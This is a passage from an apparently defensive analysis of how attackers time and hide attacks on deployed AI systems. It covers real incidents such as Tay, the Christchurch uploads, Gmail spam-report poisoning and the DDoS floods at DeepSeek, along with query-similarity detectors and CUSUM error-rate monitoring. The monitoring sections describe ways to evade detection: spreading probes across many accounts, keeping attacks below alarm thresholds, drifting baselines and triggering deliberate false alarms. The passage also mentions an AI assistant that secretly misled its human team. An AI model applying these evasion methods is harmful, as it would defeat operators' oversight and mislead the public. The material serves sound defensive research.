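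The simulation involved no real people, and the attacker knew everything about the model and the simulated person's trust. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real trust varies much more between people and tasks. Lu and colleagues (2023) had already addressed part of this problem in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*. Their algorithm estimates a person's hidden trust and uses the estimate to decide when to attack, and it did better than simpler strategies in their evaluations.

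*Learning to Lie* (2025) adds evidence from real teams, in which three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions together as part of a strategy game. The assistant secretly worked against the team. It learned how the people's trust changed and used this to lead them to worse decisions. The attack required control of the assistant, which an outsider with only query access doesn't have.

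The attacker has a reason to avoid a visible success against the social network's moderation model in September. The staff might stop trusting the model and have many more posts checked by hand in November.

### Finding out whether the attack still works

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker loses nothing by trying an exploit that no longer works, so they don't need to know whether it still does. In practice, a failed strike can expose accounts the attacker spent months building, and if the target is an election, the vote will be over before they can prepare another strike. Operators can also change an AI model without telling anyone, so the attacker may want to send a test query first, but the test might give the attack away.

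Let p be the probability that the attack still works, X the gain from a successful strike, F the cost of a failed one, and d the chance that testing lets the operator block a working attack. Striking without a test is worth

pX − (1 − p)F

An attacker who tests first strikes only if the attack works and the test hasn't exposed it, which is worth p(1 − d)X. Testing is therefore better if

(1 − p)F > p × d × X

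Human reviewers on the social network check 1% of posts, so a single test post has at most about a 1% chance of exposing the method. If p is 70%, the attacker should test whenever the loss from a failed strike would exceed 2.3% of the gain from a successful one. If the attacker needs 20 test posts, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is 18%, and testing is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about 42% of the gain.

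A single discreet test is therefore usually worth the risk for the moderation attacker, especially if it leaves the two days needed to prepare a new method. Some attacks don't allow a test. For example, an attacker who poisons a continuously learning model can't try out the trigger batch without setting off the damage.

### Attackers with no reason to wait

Waiting makes sense only if an attacker has more to gain on some days than on others. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. The stakes for them are much the same every day, so their best policy is to use an exploit immediately and for as long as it works.

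In the model, if the stakes are always s, an exploit in constant use is worth s / (1 − wS). An attacker who uses it in the current period gives up w(P − S) times that value, which is less than s whenever wP is less than 1. So even a very persistent exploit with no stealth isn't worth saving. Most spammers and fraudsters probably belong in this group, although a spammer may earn more before a holiday, and an attacker who wants to slow a service down has a reason to wait for peak load.

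The timing also depends on how easily the attacker can replace a lost attack. Axelrod and Iliev's attacker has one exploit and can't get another, but an attack on a single record, like those in the *JevBreak* tests, takes almost no effort to rebuild. That attacker has little reason to save it, and can use one today and prepare another just before the election. Saving an attack makes more sense if the attacker couldn't replace it in time, or if it was hard to find, like a method that gets many different wordings past the model.

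Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when stakes are low or moderate, because a patient attacker may be saving a stronger attack for when stakes are high. An operator who sees only routine spam can't tell whether anyone is waiting. But their timing model also implies that attackers will seldom wait if their exploits don't last, so an operator who often replaces its AI model has less reason to fear old stockpiled exploits than recently prepared attacks.

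## Has a deployed system been degraded on a schedule?

None of the cases here is a confirmed attack that someone prepared through queries and saved for a chosen date. Protesters, pranksters and spammers have disrupted deployed AI systems, or tried to. Some of them chose the date, and most relied on simple, visible weaknesses.

| Case | Access | Who set the timing | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
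| Cones on driverless cars, 2023 | Standing next to the car | Protesters, around a regulator's vote | Someone removed each cone |
| Orders for 50 Waymo cars, 2025 | Customer accounts | The organiser | Waymo stopped rides nearby until morning |
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Public conversation | Microsoft, by releasing it | Microsoft took it offline |
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Gmail accounts | The spammers, for unknown reasons | Google hasn't said |
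| Altered Christchurch videos, 2019 | Ordinary uploads | A gunman, by his attack | Facebook improved its matching, but some copies remained |

### Stopping driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel showed that a driverless car in San Francisco would stop if someone put a traffic cone on its hood. State regulators planned a July 13 vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, the companies running the cars, could expand their taxi services. The group opposed the expansion and announced a "Week of Cone" before the vote (Fortune, 2023).

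This case has the clearest political reason for its timing. The protesters needed hardly any preparation, and they needed access to the street rather than queries to the model. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two members putting a cone on an empty car and leaving on electric bikes. The car would sit with its lights flashing until someone removed the cone.

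The regulators moved the vote to August 10, according to GovTech's *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?*, and approved the expansion by three votes to one. The postponement didn't hurt the protesters, because cones still worked in August even though they had published the method on TikTok in July. They had no reason to save the method for the vote, and used it both before and after.

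The effect on the fleet was small. Mission Local followed four members on July 8, the fourth night of that week's campaign, and they targeted three cars. Waymo said it had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise said it had about 300 at night, so the group stopped less than 1% of them.

It's also unclear whether the cars' models made a mistake. Neither company explained to KQED why a cone stops a car, and the designers may have intended the cars to stop when an unexpected object appears on the hood. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied open-source driving software, said that developers make such cars very cautious because a collision is so serious. If that explains the cones, the protesters exploited a safety measure, and a car whose model recognised the cone perfectly might still have stopped.

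Two years later, a San Francisco prankster named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called the city's longest dead-end street. They all ordered a Waymo at once, and nobody got in. SFist (2025) reported that the stunt took place in July but Walz made it public only in October. Waymo charged each person $5 for not showing up.

In the account The Independent quotes, Walz says the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, mentions the overnight shutdown but not the two-block limit. Leaving out the limit makes the disruption sound much larger. Waymo didn't respond to Hong's request for comment, so the details depend mostly on Walz's word.

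Each order was an ordinary request, and the cars correctly went where customers had sent them, but the group ordered enough of them to overload a street. Walz compared the result to the end of a big concert. The group needed only customer accounts and an agreed time, and there is no sign that the date mattered to anyone else.

Driverless fleets have failed on a much larger scale without any attacker. On December 20, 2025, Waymo cars froze mid-ride across San Francisco when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Hoodline (2026) cites Waymo data showing that 1,593 cars stalled for at least two minutes, and says people had to move 64 of them in person. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after a fireworks show, and several ran out of charge (The Next Web, 2026, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled,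 snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*). To do comparable harm, an attacker would have to affect many cars at once, far more than the cones or the 50 orders did.

### Attacks on someone else's timetable

Attackers can't always choose the date of an attack. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter, and it soon began posting racist messages. In an apology reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said that it had stress-tested Tay, but that a group of people exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack during Tay's first 24 hours online. According to another page in the database, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

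Tay's attackers needed only query access, which anyone on Twitter had. Microsoft's launch date determined the date of the attack, and the attackers had very little time to prepare because most of them presumably couldn't practise on Tay before then.

There is little public evidence that Tay was poisoned, though it often appears on lists of poisoning attacks. Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that people told Tay to repeat a phrase after them, and that Tay then both posted the phrase and learned it. If Tay only repeated the phrases, the attackers never changed the model, and the harm came from the public posts. If it also learned them, it could have used them with other users. Either way, a few people's misuse led Microsoft to take Tay offline for everyone.

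In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Facebook vice-president Rosen says that the company's automatic detection missed the broadcast because there were too few examples of such videos to train it on. The video did not have to be disguised to escape detection. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

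Facebook then made a hash of the video, a compact fingerprint that lets a computer recognise similar-looking copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people posted them, so about one in five of the copies Facebook found had got past the filter.

That isn't the success rate of deliberate evasion, though. Rosen describes a core group that kept uploading versions edited to defeat the matching, but many other people altered the video by accident, for example by filming a television screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and didn't say how many were deliberate. The count of blocked copies presumably includes plain duplicates, which are much easier to catch. Neither figure includes copies that Facebook missed, and Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that some copies were still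 on the site a year later.

In another Facebook statement, *Update on New Zealand*, Sonderby (2019) says that screen recordings were especially hard to detect, so the company also began matching the soundtrack. That worked on copies whose picture had changed too much for the original method but whose sound hadn't.

This is the closest real case to the moderation example. The uploaders could see whether a copy stayed up and try a different edit if it didn't, which is query access with a yes-or-no answer. They couldn't have prepared copies in advance, because the footage didn't exist before the attack. They could have learned beforehand which edits tend to defeat video matching, but Facebook doesn't say whether anyone had. Because so many people were looking for the video on the first day, uploaders had a strong reason to try new edits immediately rather than save them.

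### Mass reports to Gmail's spam filter

Google has described attempts that look more like planned poisoning. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammers regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter will learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

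The spammers needed Gmail accounts to file the reports, but they didn't need to see inside the filter. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts they used, how long each attempt lasted or whether any attempt worked. He also doesn't explain the dates. The period includes the Christmas shopping season, when spam may well pay better, but the spammers could also have tried four times in a few months because the first three attempts failed.

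Bursztein's more general account of timing fits the idea that attackers respond to stakes. In his experience, new attacks tend to follow a product launch or a rise in what an attack can earn. For instance, when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to get free computing power from its cloud service to mine the currency. Those attackers weren't targeting an AI model, and he describes them as reacting to the price rather than waiting for it.

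He also mentions an earlier spammer who noticed that Gmail didn't display every part of certain emails. The spammer hid the names of reputable websites in an undisplayed part, apparently so that the filter would trust the message. An outsider could find this weakness by sending messages and looking at the results, and could then reuse it with any text. Bursztein doesn't say whether the trick fooled the filter, or whether the spammer held it back for a particular date.

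### Floods of traffic at DeepSeek and OpenAI

Attackers also flood AI services with traffic from many machines at once, in what are called distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks would work about as well against a shop's website.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, quickly became famous after it released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, it limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. TechTarget reported that the disruption lasted several days and that DeepSeek didn't specify the kind of attack.

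The most detailed evidence comes from NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*. NSFOCUS, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, detected three waves against the address developers used to reach DeepSeek's models, on January 25, 26 and 27. TechTarget reports that NSFOCUS also detected two waves against the chat service, on January 20 and 25. The attackers mostly used reflection, sending small requests to other people's servers with a forged return address so that much larger replies went to DeepSeek. Such traffic clogs the network connection but sends no queries to the model. When DeepSeek moved to a new address on January 28, the attackers flooded that one too.

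DeepSeek probably faced a network flood, but that may not explain the whole disruption. The waves averaged 35 minutes against the developers' address and an hour against the chat service. If each lasted about that long, the five waves total less than four hours. DeepSeek also had a rush of new users, since its app had reached the top of Apple's download chart.

Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports a claim by XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, that the attackers had hired two botnets (networks of hacked devices), one of them Rapper Bot. The authorities arrested Rapper Bot's American operator in August 2025, but his case hasn't confirmed the claim. He wiped his logs about once a week, and the surviving attack data begin in April 2025 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Lookout Eugene-Springfield's account of his August 2026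 plea agreement doesn't mention DeepSeek.

The cause of an earlier disruption at OpenAI is clearer because the company stated it. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) covers about 25 hours on November 8 and 9 and attributes the outages to abnormal traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. The Stack reported that a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited OpenAI's support for Israel. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested demand for new services as the cause. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake of taking real users for an attack.

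If OpenAI's own staff had trouble telling a flood of attack traffic from a surge in legitimate use, outsiders have little chance of recognising a latency attack, which would also cause slow answers and failed requests. The reports on both companies contain no claim that compute-heavy queries played a part, but the public evidence can't rule them out.

The evidence of deliberate timing is better for DDoS floods than for attacks on models. The first wave that NSFOCUS saw at DeepSeek came on the day R1 was released. NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, which announces its report on DDoS attacks in 2025, claims that attackers now time floods to product launches and busy periods so that their traffic is harder to pick out. NSFOCUS has a commercial interest in that claim, and its main example is again DeepSeek.

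### Preparation that leaves no public trace

Criminals pay for help preparing attacks carefully. Bursztein describes black-market services that test a malicious file against every antivirus product, and others, sold with a warranty, that automatically disguise the file until none of them detects it. A customer could save such a file to use on a chosen day, but Bursztein reports no case of this.

No stockpiled attack on an AI model has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has carried one out. The public can see a stopped car or a racist chatbot, but it knows about the campaigns against Gmail's filter only because Google described them. If a moderation model let through extra false posts on election day, many of them would look like its usual mistakes. An investigator who recognised an attack would still have to show that the attacker had found the method earlier and held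 it back. The evidence would be a few test posts from months before, which the operator may not have kept.

Some attackers also work hard to stay hidden. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Rapper Bot's operators limited most customers to 60-second attacks and kept the botnet at a size they hoped was small enough to avoid detection. In their chats, they mocked rivals for drawing attention by attacking a well-known security journalist. One operator gave investigators his chat logs after they searched his home.

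## Can monitoring catch the preparation or the strike in time?

An attack that leaves no public trace may still show up in the operator's records, because the operator can log every query its model receives. The operator can catch the preparation by spotting someone searching for a weakness, and has until the day of the strike to do so. Once the strike begins, every minute the operator takes to notice that the model is failing adds to the harm.

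### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Attackers searching for an input that evades a model usually submit many slightly different versions of one input. Ordinary users seldom do this, so an operator can look for queries that closely resemble earlier ones. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network converts every picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. If a new picture is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours in the history, the operator can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would be flagged, and noted that a real service might need fewer false alarms.

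An attacker who loses one account can carry on from another. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with earlier ones from every account. Their detector works like this:

- It rounds every colour value coarsely, which removes very small changes.
- It slides a window along the picture and converts the contents of each window into a code, which changes completely if any rounded value in the window changes. The calculation includes a secret random number, so an attacker can't work out the codes in advance.
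- It stores 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,053 to choose from.
- It flags the picture if more than 25 of the 50 codes match the fingerprint of any earlier picture.

A small alteration affects some windows and leaves the others alone, so two versions of a picture usually share most of their codes.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five search methods on four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 7 queries for four of the methods and 19 to 48 for the fifth. When the operator rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and its fingerprints for a million queries took about 2 gigabytes.

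Those searches typically needed hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas the newer label-only search described earlier averaged 131 on ResNet-50. To imitate more efficient attackers, the team removed queries from its recorded attacks and ran the detector again. With 50 queries left, the detector still caught between 89% and 100% of attacks, depending on the method. With 10 left, the range was 31% to 100%. A search would therefore have to be very short to escape this kind of detector.

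### What later tests found

Two of the later tests of Blacklight come from teams proposing their own detectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, mixed attack queries with 99 times as many ordinary ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed theirs with 5,000 distinct photographs and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras.

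| Test of Blacklight | Attack queries flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2020 | 62% to 100%, depending on the search | Under 0.1% of ordinary pictures |
| 2024 test | 71% on average | 0.77% of ordinary pictures, 31.7% of video frames |
| 2026 test, standard settings | 97% on CIFAR-10, 91% on ImageNet | 31% and 42% of all flags |
| 2026 test, settings tuned by the team | 67% on CIFAR-10, 54% on ImageNet | None |

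Most of the false alarms came from cameras. A fixed camera produces nearly identical pictures from one moment to the next, and Blacklight can't tell these from an attacker's variations. The 2026 figures are shares of all flags, so they would be worse on a service where attacks are rarer.

Detection rates in the 2024 test also varied widely around the 71% average. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 98% of the queries from some searches but only 3% from the Boundary Attack, an older label-only method. The Blacklight team had measured 95% for the same method. Their attacker needed one particular wrong label, while the 2024 attacker accepted any wrong label, so the queries may have differed considerably.

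Both rival detectors examine a series of queries instead of one pair. Lee and colleagues first collect similar queries, then test whether the model's scores follow a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores drift, while scores for camera stills should vary independently. This method caught at least 98% of attack queries, and at most 9% of its flags were false alarms. Li, Zhang and colleagues link each query to the closest earlier one and look for unusually large clusters, which cut false alarms on video frames to 0.23%.

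Waiting for a series of queries takes longer. Both detectors needed about 20 queries on average, and the 2026 one needed about 45 on ImageNet. That would still interrupt a search of 131 queries, but it might be too slow for the text attacks in the *JevBreak* tests, where a successful search took a median of 17 to 72 calls.

Attackers who adapt their searches to such detectors have often defeated them. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attacks had average success rates of 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar detector.

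An operator can't remove false alarms just by requiring a closer match, because the detector then misses more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that the best possible detection rate has a ceiling. For a given measure of similarity, the ceiling rises with

M / (β × (1 − false alarm rate))

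where M is the average distance between ordinary pictures and β is the size of the attacker's random changes. Fewer false alarms therefore mean a lower ceiling. In practice, this ceiling is often too high to matter, because ordinary pictures are so far apart. Li, Shan and colleagues found them 20 to 380 times further apart than consecutive attack queries. The trade-off also appeared in measurements, however, when Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on large samples from two image collections.

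### Using such a detector on the social network

Suppose the social network had a detector for posts that worked as well as Blacklight did in its original test. At 8.64 million posts a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 8,640 false flags. If an attacker sent 1,000 test posts that day and the detector flagged 96% of them, about one flag in ten would be genuine.

The real proportion would probably be much lower, because near-identical posts are normal on a social network, where people share the same pictures and copy each other's jokes. Similarity detection suits a paid image-labelling service better, since few customers have reason to submit the same photograph fifty times with tiny changes.

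The operator's response also has to allow for mistakes in detection. Closing an account seriously harms an innocent customer but barely delays an attacker who has other accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues prefer to reject only the flagged queries, which barely affects ordinary users but works only if the detector flags nearly all of the attacker's queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who does close accounts could first wait for a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to detection.

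For a timed attack, how long the operator keeps the records may matter more than how quickly the detector works. Blacklight deletes its fingerprints about once a day to save space. The fastest search in the team's tests took 1,125 queries, so an attacker who waited for the next deletion after each rejection would have needed about three years. At roughly one query a day, a search of 131 queries would take a little over four months, and an attacker preparing for an election may well have that long.

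The operator could keep fingerprints for longer, so that it could find a search weeks after it happened and still have time to act before the strike. At 2 gigabytes per million posts, the social network would add about 17 gigabytes a day, or 6 terabytes a year, which is affordable. It would also have to keep the same secret number, or the old codes wouldn't match the new ones. Keeping both would weaken users' privacy, because anyone who obtained both could check whether a user had ever sent a particular picture.

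### Preparation with little to detect

Some preparation involves no suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues point out that their method, by definition, can't detect an attack built entirely offline. An attacker who develops the attack on a surrogate model may query the real one only once, to confirm the result, and a monitor can't find a pattern in a single query.

The simplest search is to try ordinary inputs until one fails, and it doesn't produce similar queries either. At a 2% error rate, an attacker needs up to 228 different posts to be 99% sure of finding a mistake. The attacker could spread these over 20 accounts and 60 days, so that each account posts about once every five days. Reviewers who check 1% of posts would probably see two or three of them, and each would look like an ordinary bad post.

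Attackers can obtain far more than 20 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across the company's interface and other firms' cloud platforms. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, which exceeds the 17,280 needed to supply a tenth of the social network's posts, and mixed its queries with ordinary customers' requests. The people running these networks wanted to copy Anthropic's model, not degrade it, and Anthropic detected one such campaign while it was still running. But copying a model requires a lot of traffic, so a small search for one weakness would be harder to detect.

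Pooling evidence across accounts helps catch attacks that are split among them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an automated attack in which one language model splits a forbidden hacking task among others working through separate accounts, so that each conversation looks harmless. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false alarm rates. Their monitor instead gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If enough suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, this caught the attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for roughly 99% of requests.

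The advantage shrank as the amount of ordinary traffic grew, which is a problem for a large public service. The method also needs the parts of a hacking task to have something in common. An attacker who posts unrelated false claims to see which ones stay up may give the monitor much less to group.

For chatbots and other language-model applications, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for successive prompts that differ by only a few characters, and for accounts that repeatedly stop just short of their quota. Honest customers with heavy usage also come close to their quota, so neither sign proves much alone. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It judges prompts individually at first, then looks for patterns once a session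 is long enough. It tracks each session separately, so an attacker can avoid being judged on earlier prompts by opening a new session.

### Detecting a change in the error rate

If preparation goes unnoticed, the operator can still detect the strike from its effects. Reviewers on the social network check one randomly chosen decision per second. When attack posts make up a tenth of traffic, the error rate rises from 2% to 11.8%. The operator wants to notice this rise quickly, without setting off an alarm every time two mistakes happen to occur close together.

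The standard statistical method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It gives each checked decision a score, called the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is during an attack with how probable it is normally:

score = ln(probability under attack / probability normally)

A wrong decision scores ln(0.118 / 0.02) = +1.775. A right one scores ln(0.882 / 0.98) = −0.1054. The detector adds up these scores but never lets the sum fall below zero:

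new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. In normal times, the average score is −0.068 per check, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. During the attack, the average is

D = 0.118 × 1.775 − 0.882 × 0.1054 = 0.1165

and the sum climbs. D is the divergence between attacked and normal behaviour, a measure of how much evidence of the attack each check provides on average.

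The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Let γ be the average number of checks between false alarms. A threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ. With γ at one million checks, or 11.6 days, the threshold is 13.8. Eight wrong decisions in a row would reach it. To a first approximation, the average delay is then

ln(γ) / D = 13.8 / 0.1165 ≈ 119 checks

or about two minutes. Chance would often make the actual delay a minute shorter or longer. The attacker gets about 1,190 false posts past the model in that time, compared with 864,000 over a full day.

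Because the formula uses the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 20 seconds to the delay. A sudden, severe failure is easier to catch. If poisoning made a model's accuracy collapse in a single update, as in the experiment described earlier, the alarm would need about 20 checks to detect the collapse.

### Smaller attacks do more harm before the alarm

An attacker who sends fewer posts causes a smaller change, which takes longer to detect. The table assumes the operator designed the CUSUM for an attack of exactly that size.

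| Attacker's share of posts | Overall error rate | D | Average delay | False posts before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 0.1165 | 2 minutes | 1,190 |
| 1% | 2.98% | 0.0021 | 1.8 hours | 6,480 |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.000024 | More than 6 days | All 8,640 sent on election day |

Cutting the attack to a tenth of its size makes the delay before the alarm about 55 times as long, so more than five times as many false posts get through. The smallest attack would probably go undetected until after the vote. An attacker who knows about the monitoring therefore has a reason to keep the attack small, though a small attack can't do much harm unless the individual posts spread widely.

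A detector designed for a large attack can miss a smaller one altogether. With the scores calculated for an 11.8% error rate, the sum rises on average only if the real rate is above 5.6%. At 2.98%, it would keep returning to zero. To address this, operators can run several sums side by side, each designed for a different size of attack.

Choosing which posts to check also helps. Suppose four posts a second normally concern voting, and the attacker adds one. The error rate among those five posts is 21.6%, compared with 2.98% overall. If reviewers check one voting post a second, D rises to 0.339 and the average delay falls from 1.8 hours to 41 seconds. The operator would need a way to pick out posts about voting, such as a keyword list or another model, and the attacker might word posts to avoid it. But a system that only sorts posts by subject can be set broadly, even if it then includes some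 posts that aren't about voting.

Reviewers also miss some of the model's errors. A false claim about one county's polling hours may look correct to a reviewer who has never been there. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, both before and during the attack, the two-minute delay doubles to about four minutes.

### When the labels arrive late

All these delays assume that a reviewer checks each post immediately. If the reviewer's labels arrive a day late, the alarm sounds a day and two minutes after the strike begins. By then the attacker has sent all 864,000 posts and the polls have closed.

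No statistical improvement can make up for this, since it could save at most the two minutes. On important days, the operator would do better to have a few reviewers check recent posts, even if most reviewers still work through a backlog. At one check every ten seconds, the small group would still detect the large attack in only about 20 minutes.

The delay can be much longer for a model whose right answers depend on later events. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer reads a statement. An attacker can choose such a model partly because its mistakes take weeks to discover.

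### Monitoring without labels

An operator can also monitor quantities that need no human judgement, such as the share of posts the model removes or its confidence scores. These can be measured immediately and across all posts.

Suppose the model normally removes 5% of posts. If attack posts make up a tenth of the traffic and the model allows them all, the removal rate falls to 4.5%. The change is small, with a D of only 0.00027 per post, but the model classifies 100 posts a second. With false alarms again averaging one every 11.6 days, a CUSUM on the removal rate would detect the change after about 68,000 posts, or 11 minutes. That is slower than prompt human checks but much faster than waiting for next-day labels.

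The ordinary removal rate varies because people post different things at night, at weekends and during an election, but the calculation treats it as constant. If the rate often moves by half a percentage point for innocent reasons, the detector will sound an alarm each time, and an alarm will be only weak evidence that the model is wrong. The operator can use the removal rate to decide where to send reviewers, but will still need them.

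Monitoring the model's confidence has a similar limitation. In the *JevBreak* tests, even failed attacks often lowered confidence enough to send the record to a person, so an unusual number of such records could reveal an attack in progress. But an attacker who has prepared carefully may use only posts that the model allows with high confidence.

User reports are a partial substitute for labels. They can arrive quickly, but Facebook received the first report of the Christchurch broadcast 29 minutes after it began. Attackers can also file false reports.

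### Shifting baselines and deliberate false alarms

An operator may compare today's error rate with a recent average instead of a fixed figure, to allow for innocent changes. An attacker could try to raise the error rate slowly enough that the average rises with it. Suppose the average covers the past week, the error rate starts at 2%, and the attacker adds a tenth of a percentage point each day. After 60 days, the error rate is 8%, but the average is about 7.6%, so the detector doesn't flag the difference.

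This makes little sense for someone saving an attack. To reach 8%, the attacker has to send more than half a million false posts a day in the final days, which gives reviewers plenty of examples. When the rate then jumps to 11.8% on election day, the detector takes about 21 minutes instead of two, so the attacker has revealed the method over two months to gain 19 minutes. An operator can remove even this delay by also comparing the error rate with a fixed figure from before the drift.

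Deliberate false alarms are a more practical threat. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker may flood a similarity detector with similar queries that are not part of an attack, and they included such queries in their tests. This takes little effort and reveals nothing about the real method. Setting off the error-rate alarm demands more of the attacker, who has to cause real mistakes and may use up some of the prepared posts.

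Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms tenfold delays detection by only about 20 seconds. The larger risk is that people stop taking the alarm seriously. Reviewers who have investigated a false alarm every morning for a month may not hurry on election day. The operator can reduce this risk by making the first response small, for example by checking 50 recent posts before waking anyone up.

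### Slow answers that are still correct

An operator has to monitor more than accuracy to catch a latency attack. Gu and colleagues list signals that might reveal one, including response times, repetitive outputs, cut-off answers and changes in confidence. Most of these don't require a reviewer. The server can record how much work each request took as soon as the request finishes.

In the earlier queueing example, the attacker replaced 2% of requests with ones that took 20 times as long. Suppose one ordinary request in 1,000 also takes that long. The attack then raises the share of very long requests from 0.1% to about 2.1%, which gives a D of 0.044. With one false alarm per million requests, a CUSUM would detect the attack after about 313 requests. At peak traffic, that many requests arrive in roughly 450 units of time, whereas the queue takes thousands of units to reach its full length.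 The operator could therefore learn of the attack before most of the delay had built up.

Counting long requests works better here than measuring how long users wait. Waiting times also rise when the service is popular, and OpenAI's staff have mistaken an attack for popularity and vice versa. An ordinary surge brings more requests, but it shouldn't make each one take more work. A change in the mix of customers could do that, so if a large customer starts asking a chatbot to write long reports, it will set off a false alarm.

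### From the alarm to the fix

The harm continues after the alarm until somebody stops it. If an attack causes harm at a steady rate, the total is

harm = rate × (detection delay + response time)

On the social network, the large attack gets 10 false posts a second past the model. With a detection delay of two minutes and a response time of 30 minutes, about 19,000 false posts get through. If the response takes four hours, about 145,000 get through, and instant detection would prevent less than 1% of the harm.

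Much of the response time goes into finding the cause. The alarm shows that the error rate has risen, but not whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or a news story the model has never encountered. Someone has to read the wrongly allowed posts, work out what they have in common and find a way to block them without blocking accurate voting information. They also need permission to make the change, which may be hard to get quickly on election day, when a mistaken takedown would make the news.

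The attacker can lengthen this time by striking at, say, three in the morning, when few people are on duty and the person who understands the model is probably asleep. Few readers are awake then either, but false posts about polling hours will still be up in the morning. Timing a latency attack is harder, because slow answers at night affect hardly anyone, and the peak load that makes the attack effective usually comes when the operator's staff are at work.

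An automatic response would remove most of this delay, for instance by holding back every post that resembles those reviewers have just marked as wrong. It would also make false alarms more harmful, since an attacker could trigger one to get accurate posts held back. If the operator knows the date, it can avoid part of the problem by putting reviewers and engineers on duty from the night before and deciding in advance what they may switch off without asking.

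## How often, and when, should the model be updated?

An update can remove a weakness that the operator doesn't know about, which monitoring can't do. But most updates are meant to improve accuracy or add newer data, so they can weaken a stored attack only as a side effect. The benefit of updating more often depends on how likely an old attack is to work on the new version and how quickly the attacker can prepare another.

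### How long prepared attacks last

The longest test covers five years of image classifiers. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) altered images to fool four leading ImageNet models from 2015, then tried the same images on later models. They had full access to the four original models but never adjusted the images for the later ones, much like an attacker who prepares once and waits.

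The table shows some of the results. The last column is the fall in accuracy as a share of normal accuracy, which roughly measures how often the attack still worked.

| Model | Year | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on the altered images | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% | 86% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
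| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
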